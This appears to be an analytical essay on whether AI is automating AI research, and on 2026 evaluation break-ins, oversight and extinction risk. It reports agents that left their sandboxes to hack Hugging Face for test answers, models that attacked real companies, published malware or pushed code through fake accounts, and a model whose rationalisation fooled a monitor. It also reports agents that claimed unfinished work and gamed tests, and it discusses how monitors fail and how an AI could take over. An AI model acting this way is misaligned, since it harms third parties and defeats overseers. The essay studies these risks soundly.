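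The agreement with staff estimates is weak support, for reasons METR itself has given. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the survey's sample size and wording and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Later that month, METR (2026) published its own survey, which separated how much *faster* AI made people's tasks from how much more *valuable* their work became. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster, but their work may not be ten times more valuable, because colleagues may have needed only one chart.

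Experiments would be better than surveys, but they are getting harder to run. The usual design randomly assigns tasks to developers with AI either allowed or forbidden. METR (2026) found that developers were holding back some tasks because they dreaded doing them without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If AI helps most with the tasks developers hold back, the experiment will underestimate its benefit.

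Another approach starts from what researchers produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, applied several standard economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

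A commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that the work that isn't coding limits the gains from faster coding. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every unit of useful code requires a fixed amount of thinking. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their output of useful code. An eightfold increase in code means either that the amount of thinking required per unit isn't fixed or that much of the extra code adds little.

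### OpenAI's rating

No outside group has published anything comparable about OpenAI's research, but OpenAI rates its own models. Since April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* has tracked three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model rates High for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The next level, Critical, is for models that can do AI research entirely by themselves.

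GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model to reach High, a rating OpenAI gave it in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High, and neither had any of the three GPT-5.6 models when OpenAI released them earlier in the year. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Astra is the first such model that OpenAI is "deploying externally", so an unreleased model may have reached High sooner.

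High is a rating for an assistant, so it doesn't by itself show that people have become unnecessary. It does mark a change within one year at one company, and OpenAI had little to gain in reputation by announcing it. The same document also gives researchers reason to rely less on that assistant, because both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. A researcher who can't trust a report has to redo part of the job, and the formula counts that time in the human share.

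### Two rejected papers

Most tests of AI research score AI systems on how much they improve a fixed measure, such as how fast a program trains a small model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the six-day experiment that R&D World described, which tested something closer to a researcher's whole job. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, helped lead the experiment.

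They call the method a *shadow evaluation*. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the question, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The agent could not look up the answer because the paper was not yet public. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

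Both authors rejected the papers they received, giving overall scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The highest score in any category was 3 out of 4, for originality. One paper was about personas in language models, and the other was about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. The authors said that the data and experiments were poorly justified and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

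The agents did all the engineering without human help. They understood the questions and proposed directions much like the original authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours left and less than half of their model budget spent, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

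The agents fell short despite extensive feedback. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, where a good researcher would have designed a better experiment or started again.

Two papers are too small a sample to rule out much. Agents that succeeded on 78% of such questions would still fail on both about 5% of the time. The agents' specific mistakes are more informative than the number of failures, and Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same mistakes when they repeated one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it.

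The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. That could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so. It is unlikely to explain why the authors didn't accept the drafts, since the AI reviewers, who had no paper of their own to defend, didn't accept them either.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Kirgis and colleagues published in August and planned to repeat the study on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Companies have released several stronger models since. *Into the Unknown* (2026), from October, gives a partial update. It set nine agents open research problems based on 15 papers. Most of the 135 submissions failed basic integrity checks. In 90, the paper did not match its own code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent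 had not done.

GPT-6 Astra came closest, with 4 of its 15 submissions nearly meeting the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had three, Claude Fable 5 had two, and the other five agents had none. Newer models seem to be better at open research, but they were still far from reliable in October, and the test doesn't include the models that topped the rankings in November.

False claims of finished work are an especially serious problem because about half the submissions contained one, so nobody could have used any of them without checking. A company might be able to reduce the human work by having other models check the submissions, as Anthropic did with Claude's mathematics, but here those models would have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean.

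These failures can be reconciled with METR's results, because METR studied what people and AI achieve together, whereas Kirgis and colleagues took the people away. If AI can do the engineering while people choose the questions, notice dead ends and decide what would count as an answer, a laboratory could get much faster and still be unable to run for a week without them. In the formula, f would be large and s larger, but the judgment that people still supply would limit the total speed-up.

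### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this limit will soon disappear. At the start of the year, he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. He now expects it by 2030, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

Patel accepts that AI is much better at settling well-defined problems than at inventing new theories. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems "can ask powerful questions". But Patel points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem despite this weakness, and he argues that the weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so one good new concept is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies want whatever makes a model smarter or cheaper to train, even if nobody knows why it works.

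Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because its main ingredients, including a technique called attention, were already known. If so, the field lacked somebody to try the right combination. Patel expects AI to be superb at that, because it is persistent and knows the literature of every neighbouring field.

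This is a better argument than a general appeal to fast progress, and it weakens the evidence from the shadow evaluations, because the agents' papers failed partly by standards that don't matter for self-improvement. Conference reviewers judge papers on originality, clear writing and a fair account of earlier work, but a company would gladly accept an unoriginal, badly explained trick that cut its training costs by a tenth.

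Still, picking suitable evidence and abandoning a hopeless approach matter in a company too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't learn which hypotheses are worth testing just by trying to raise a score. Owen and Bye's experiment is harder for Patel to explain away, because its agents did have a score to improve and still fell far short of a technique people had invented.

The larger difficulty is that AI research results can't be checked as reliably as mathematical proofs. The program Lean can verify a proof, but a training experiment gives only a noisy measurement, and a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The more ideas an AI tries, the more often a useless one will look good by luck.

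Suppose a system tests 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are useful. Each test detects a useful idea 80% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5% of the time. About 8 useful ideas and 50 useless ones will pass, so around 86% of the ideas that pass will be flukes. Testing those ideas again would leave about 6 useful ones and 2 or 3 flukes. A company can therefore search this way, but the extra tests take computing power, and tests on the largest models take the most.

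Patel's comparison is probably right for AI research where small, cheap experiments give reliable results. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases where agents have beaten people at such work, including speeding up the training of small models and using a weak model to train a stronger one. They also cite OpenAI's July statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks, though this does not appear in the 81-page system card for those models. The comparison is much weaker for decisions about a company's largest training runs, because the company can afford only a few of them.

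### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI learns to do all of the research, it won't necessarily set off runaway progress. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argues this in a guest essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology. But on the best current data, he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

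A simple series gives an idea of how large that gap is. Suppose that each improvement in AI makes possible further improvements worth a fraction g of the first. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, g is between 0.1 and 0.2, and self-improvement adds only 11% to 25% to the initial improvement. As g approaches 1, the total grows without limit. Hardly anyone disputes that the loop exists, but that is very different from showing that it can sustain itself.

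Naam argues mostly from diminishing returns. Large gains on AI benchmarks turn into much smaller gains in real research. Ideas get harder to find, and companies have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up the same pace. Better AI may therefore be needed just to prevent a slowdown, without causing an explosion, which is the case where r is below 1 in the feedback condition.

Naam wrote in his 27 September essay that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. That claim dated quickly, as METR reported about five weeks later that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. His view was reasonable given what the public could see in September, and he warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be next.

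But faster progress doesn't refute his main argument. Moving more work from people to AI speeds up research even if r is far below 1. If AI did half of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the pace would double without any feedback. An explosion requires the gains to continue *after* AI has taken over the work, and no company has reached that point.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from going further over the next year. This is evidence against an early slowdown, if one trusts METR's reading of material that Anthropic redacted. But it doesn't cover the many doublings that a true explosion would need, and the diminishing returns Naam describes could still set in later.

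The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that it matters much in practice, because he expects AI to surpass people in most or all respects fairly soon either way. Smith may well be right if the question is whether people could lose control of AI at some point, but an explosion would make a large difference to the timing. People would probably have years to study systems slightly better than themselves if r is below 1, but they might have months if it is well above 1.

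### Measurements that are missing

In a METR update from late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter to AI research are also getting harder to measure. More benchmark scores probably won't settle how much the research still needs people. The most useful measurements would test the research with the people removed, the AI removed or the computing power held fixed.

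- **Shadow evaluations on a larger scale.** Researchers would give the newest models the questions of 30 or more unpublished papers and mix the results with papers by people, so that graders didn't know which was which. If agents failed on all 30, their true success rate would probably be below 10%. If graders accepted their papers about as often as the human ones, the critics would lose their best evidence that AI research needs human judgment. A second version, with training improvements in place of papers, would test Patel's claim directly.
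- **Weeks without the latest AI.** A company would choose teams at random to work for a short period with a model from the year before, on the same projects and with the same computing power. Since the teams couldn't hold back their favourite tasks, this would avoid much of the selection that spoiled METR's experiments. It would be expensive, and the teams would hate it.
- **A record of human decisions.** For every improvement that went into a new model, the company would note who proposed it, who chose to keep testing it and whether a person overruled the AI along the way. Claude "leading" 26% of the work would mean much more if people rarely had to change its course. If they often did, the figure would overstate how much Anthropic could hand over.
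- **Returns on research effort.** To estimate r, researchers would track how much computing power a company needs to train a model of a given ability, and compare the fall in that figure with the growth in research labour, human and AI together. They would have to separate the effect of extra computing power for experiments. An r below 1 over several generations of models would support Naam, and an r well above 1 would mean that full automation could lead to an explosion.

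Some of these numbers probably exist already. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw evidence at Anthropic that it could not describe in public, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the full report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

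## What the 2026 security incidents show about oversight

An AI system that can finish a job without human help may still do harm unless people oversee it. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers while the companies were testing how well the models could hack.

### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking exercises. It had loosened the models' usual safeguards to see everything they could do. It had meant to keep them off the internet, but the agents got out. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, they broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to the test, and reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)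 found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth on 9 September. In each one, Claude was doing an exercise that required it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open.

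| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Broke into Hugging Face for the answers to a test | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found out about seven months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | It recognised that the company was real and carried on |
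| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems ran | The public repository removed the software after about an hour |
| An internal Anthropic research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | The model realised that the target was real and stopped |

Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of its four incidents while they were happening. The two victims it managed to reach in July had not noticed either. Reading the records by hand would not have helped much. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which contained a break-in. Someone who read a random tenth of the runs, more than 14,000 records, would have missed all six about half the time (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). Anthropic therefore used AI to search, and later had Claude review 9.2 million records that a simpler scan had flagged. At this scale, AI already does much of what people call human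 oversight.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a faulty setup can't explain what the model did there. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes.

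### The argument over "going rogue"

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that "rogue" is the wrong word for such behaviour. He explains that a control program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and prompts the model again with the result, with no person involved. Language models produce plausible text, and a plausible plan isn't always an acceptable one. A junior engineer who had to break into a test server would know not to steal the answers instead, but a model might generate a plan to do so. Newport compares running such a system to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. If the dog damages the neighbours' cars, whoever attached the weedwhacker is at fault. He calls it "spectacularly negligent" to let these systems run for days without monitoring them.

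In an earlier essay, Newport argued that getting past network restrictions and into servers is what ExploitGym is for. He also cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, similarly says that basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in. She adds that talk of machines with their own intentions absolves OpenAI while making its products look unstoppable.

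There is good evidence of negligence. After the break-in, OpenAI said it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions, not only single steps. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that this should already have been standard. Mitchell blamed the engineers too.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, accepts almost all of these facts but calls the claim that the models didn't go rogue "deeply misleading". He points out in *Going rogue* that OpenAI's agents kept their assigned goal of scoring well on the test. The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI told to make paperclips, also keeps its goal, and it causes a catastrophe by pursuing that goal with relentless competence. Hearing that an AI hasn't "gone rogue" isn't much comfort if an AI could destroy the world without doing so.

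Häggström also had to answer people who thought that OpenAI had staged the incident for publicity. That is hard to believe, because Hugging Face announced that an unknown intruder had been in its systems, and OpenAI admitted responsibility only a week later.

Newport and Häggström can both be right, because they use the word "rogue" differently. Newport denies that these models acquired goals of their own, and nobody has shown that any of them did. Häggström is worried that they went far beyond what anyone intended in pursuit of the goals they had, which is what happened. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent was "definitely rogue" in Häggström's sense, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

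The word doesn't settle who is to blame, either. Khlaaf fears that it excuses the company, but a company has more reason to contain a product that tends to exceed its instructions. Isolating a test environment would probably have been enough in July, but isolation is a less complete solution for agents that customers buy because they can use the internet.

Newport's explanation of why the models misbehaved is less convincing than his case against the companies. He thinks language models are simply unpredictable. But when Anthropic rebuilt elements of the incidents as simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in one of them about 80% of the time. Engineers can at least measure behavior this regular and try to train it away.

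He is right that the danger comes from a particular kind of AI. Nobody worries that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, will start hacking. Unfortunately, the dangerous kind, language models that act in a loop, is also what AI companies sell as agents and use to speed up their own research.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's view was at first close to Newport's. In July, it described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the control program that connects a model to its tools. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress much the same in a letter that it later walked back.

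The July explanation relied on what Claude had written while it worked. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers it reached showed the year as 2026. Anthropic took this belief to be an honest mistake.

Anthropic tested that interpretation for its September assessment. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record and changed the evidence it was given to see whether it would act differently. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had no stake in the exercise, and these were much more likely to recognise that a system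 was real.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and calls this *biased reasoning*. It also found that the models kept pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm, which it calls *recklessness*. Both are forms of misalignment. The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by chance, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

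However, the misalignment was narrow. Each run involved one copy of Claude working on the exercise Anthropic had set, and the company found no sign that the models had other goals or tried to hide what they had done. It believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. The harm therefore came from both the human error that exposed outsiders to Claude and Claude's own faults.

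### Why METR thought the risk was low

If a system is safe only under supervision, somebody has to make sure that the supervision is present and that it works. Companies have failed to meet even the simpler requirement, that it be present. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, describes another case from the company's August disclosures, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted.

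Oversight can also fail when it is in place. Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the records of its three main incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated. Adding a second monitor of the same kind might not help much. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but close to 10% if the same argument fooled both.

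In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported for AISI that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had already examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim is true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public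 version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also considers it very unlikely that they have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did have such a misalignment, the company claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

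Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. These are much stronger reasons to discount METR's praise than its criticism, since social ties would presumably make METR less critical.

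### From "needs oversight" to "is safe"

People who find it reassuring that AI still needs oversight are assuming that the oversight is what keeps AI safe. METR's judgment suggests that, at Anthropic in July, something else was mostly responsible. A simple product separates the possible reasons why a risk is low:

chance of catastrophe = a × m × c

Here a is the chance that a system attempts something catastrophic, m is the chance that supervision fails to stop the attempt, and c is the chance that an attempt nobody stops would succeed. Suppose a is 1%, m is 50% and c is 0.1%. The risk is then 1 in 200,000, even though supervision fails half the time. If better models raise c to 10% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1 in 2,000. Bringing it back to 1 in 200,000 would require supervision that misses only one attempt in 200 instead of one in two.

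These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches METR's judgment. A low risk that comes from a small c is little evidence that supervision works. c rises as companies make their models more capable, and Anthropic has released stronger models since July. The audits and access limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could lower m, but only if companies use them, and OpenAI and Anthropic both ran dangerous tests in 2026 without adequate isolation.

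It doesn't follow that extinction is likely, because *a* would also have to be substantial. The incidents provide little evidence that it is, since the models were trying to complete exercises. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, but it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Häggström would point to Bostrom's argument that many aims give a capable system reasons to gather resources. That may be right, but it concerns stronger systems than the ones in these incidents, so the incidents can't confirm it.

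The harm was also limited, and people responded. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and rethought how it designs tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the paused tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Barnett and colleagues are counting on this kind of correction.

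### How to tell whether oversight is keeping pace

A year without a serious incident would be weak evidence, since Anthropic apparently had several quiet months before it looked at its records. Better evidence would come from directly measuring *monitorability*, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

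Outside testers could plant unauthorized actions in a company's ordinary work, without warning the staff, and count how many the monitors stopped before they took effect. The testers would have to use kinds of actions the company hadn't seen, because Anthropic's live monitors did well on incidents it already knew about. If the monitors stopped all of 300 planted actions, their true miss rate on such actions would probably be below 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The testers would also have to count false alarms, since a monitor that blocked every action would miss nothing but be unusable. If the miss rate fell with each new generation of models, oversight would be improving relative to the models. If it stayed the same, the risk would still rise as the models became more capable.

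Human oversight can't rely on asking models what they did. When AISI tested models for cheating, every one attempted it, and they didn't reliably admit it when asked.

Better behaviour would also help, but apparent improvements are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested. The improvement also doesn't extend to every company, since AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

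A model that suspects a test might also behave worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Researchers could vary how realistic the same situation looks and record how real each model judges it to be. If the models behaved equally well at every level of realism, that would be a reason to credit the training. If they behaved much better or much worse when the situation seemed real, the test results couldn't predict what they will do outside tests.

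Outsiders also need enough access to check what the companies report. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* that the public can't fully verify OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the break-ins. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. In August, before the investigation began, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR when it found records of the January break-in, which its first search had missed.

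## Whether a superintelligent system could cause extinction

METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A superintelligence presumably would be. But even if a company built one, people lost control of it, and it was hostile or indifferent to them, extinction would still require every human to die. No disaster in history has come close to that, and it would be hard to bring about because people live almost everywhere on Earth and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

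### RAND's attempt to build an extinction scenario

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, one of the most careful public studies of whether AI could cause human extinction. They started from the sceptical hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by constructing one. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

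RAND researchers examined three threats and reached a different conclusion about each. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes these conclusions.

- **Nuclear weapons.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Pathogens.** They couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out either.
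- **Geoengineering,** or deliberately changing the climate. Ordinary carbon emissions wouldn't be enough, but mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they weren't sure how AI would help to bring it about.

Vermeer writes that every one of these scenarios would be immensely challenging to carry out. It is easy to underestimate the distance between a catastrophe and extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and survivors in separate places give humanity many chances. Suppose that 100 isolated communities remained, and that a disaster had a 95% chance of wiping out each one, independently of the others. The chance that it would wipe out all of them is

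0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%.

A drastic change in the climate would affect every refuge at once, so the communities' chances of survival would no longer be independent. The odds would also change if each community faced the same danger twice. The chance that none survived would then be (1 − 0.05²)^100, or about 78%. Unlike a natural disaster, a hostile AI might seek out the survivors and attack again, provided that it was still running.

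RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Hiltzik cites the study as support for dismissing the danger, and writes that the researchers thought they probably should rule extinction out. This overstates their conclusion. Vermeer himself says it's "not absurd to say" that AI could one day kill us all.

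The first item on the list seems to contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, who think people could die as a side effect of whatever an AI was pursuing. RAND's team considered extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless somebody or something deliberately sought it. In the climate scenario, part of their reasoning was that anyone producing so much gas would have to hide it from other people. But an AI that had already taken power would have nobody to hide from, and it could ruin the climate through its own industry without having any view about humans. RAND's finding that extinction requires intent therefore applies to a world in which people can still intervene.

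Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the strongest greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund safety research. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrived.

### An AI's need for maintainers

An AI that could plan decades ahead without human advice could still stop working because nobody was left to run the power stations. Better reasoning doesn't remove this dependence on people. In RAND's pathogen scenario, as quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure that AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

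Without people, electricity would probably fail first, since many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel and grids need crews to repair them. Chips would last longer. If 10% of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after six and a half years. Making new ones requires some of the world's most specialised factories, which depend on machines and materials from many countries. Every pump and cable in a data centre would also eventually need a person or machine to repair it.

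An AI wouldn't have to be self-sufficient forever to be dangerous. It would only have to outlast us, and with a stock of spare chips and its own solar panels, it might run for several years. But without people it would slowly break down, so an AI with long-term aims would have a strong reason to keep them alive until machines could replace them. That reason wouldn't restrain an AI that didn't care about its own survival or that misjudged how much it needed people.

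Progress in robotics would gradually remove this protection. To replace human workers, robots would have to mine, build, run power stations, and make chips and more robots, not just do housework. Suppose such an economy has 1,000 essential steps and robots have an independent 99.9% chance of mastering each one. The chance that they could do all 1,000 is only about 37% (0.999^1000). A single missing step could stop everything, which is a reason to expect AI to depend on people's physical work for longer than it needs their ideas. But a superintelligence might redesign the whole process around what its robots could do, or keep some people to do the rest.

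That last option weakens this protection, because an AI that needs human labour doesn't necessarily need human consent. It could pay people, lie to them or threaten them, and many might never find out who they were working for. The need for maintainers is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone soon after taking power, but it gives little reason to think that people would keep power.

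People can measure AI's dependence on human workers, unlike the aims of a future superintelligence. Governments could record how long data centres, power stations and chip factories can run with nobody inside, and what share of repairs machines do by themselves. If those figures stayed low, extinction within a few years would look much less likely, whatever AI had achieved in mathematics.

### Marcus's objection about mechanism

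Marcus supposes, for the sake of argument, that machines want to take over, are superintelligent and can't be unplugged. Even then, he argues, someone would have to explain how motive and superintelligence lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He says he has never seen anyone who fears this outcome address the question with sophistication. The best attempt he knows of is Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He credits it with making people take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of how humanity would die weak and unconvincing.

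Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons why a superintelligence would end up killing people. People might interfere with it, for instance by building a rival. It would also have uses for the land, energy and materials that keep people alive, and its factories might leave the planet too hot to live on. Their book illustrates the argument with the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its makers and eventually destroys humanity, though they don't expect events to follow that story.

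Some people who argue that a superintelligent system could cause extinction refuse to predict how it would do so, because they think a weaker party can't know how a stronger one will win. Anyone who plays Stockfish, a chess program far better than any human, can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. A player who could predict those moves would be as good at chess as Stockfish.

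The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of such dangers, made a similar reply to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It complained that RAND's researchers had tried to look inside the mind of something vastly smarter than themselves, and had given no reason why a future AI should limit itself to three kinds of attack. When a reader asked for even one example of a strategy that RAND had missed, the group answered that an AI in control of a population could do whatever it liked. That explains why the AI would have the opportunity to cause extinction, but it doesn't describe a new method.

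The reply corrects one mistake, which is to treat our failure to think of a method as evidence that none exists. A superintelligence could presumably use any route that three RAND researchers found, and others they missed.

But the chess comparison assumes most of what Marcus is asking about. We know that Stockfish can checkmate us because the rules allow it, both sides start with the same pieces, and the program has a long record of winning. Even a brilliant player can't give checkmate with only a king left. We know of no rule that makes human extinction impossible, but we also don't know how far intelligence can make up for a lack of factories, energy or time. "It will find a way" is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain how extinction would happen. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could accept the whole chess argument and change their mind only slightly.

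However, nobody could fully meet Marcus's standard in public, because a sophisticated, detailed account of how to kill everyone would be dangerous to publish. Outsiders will therefore mostly see conclusions like RAND's. Those conclusions partly answer Marcus, because they come from researchers who doubted that a route to extinction existed and then found two they couldn't dismiss.

### Forecasts as prophecy

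Vermeer also objects to putting numbers on the risk. Hiltzik quotes him as saying that predictions of extinction pass for quantitative forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because they all rely on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would unfold. Recht (2026) similarly argues in *The Doom Franchise* that charts and simulations make forecasts of doom seem more objective than they are. He cites a precedent from the 1970s. Paul Ehrlich had already predicted mass hunger in *The Population Bomb*, and the computer model in *The Limits to Growth* then made similar fears look scientific.

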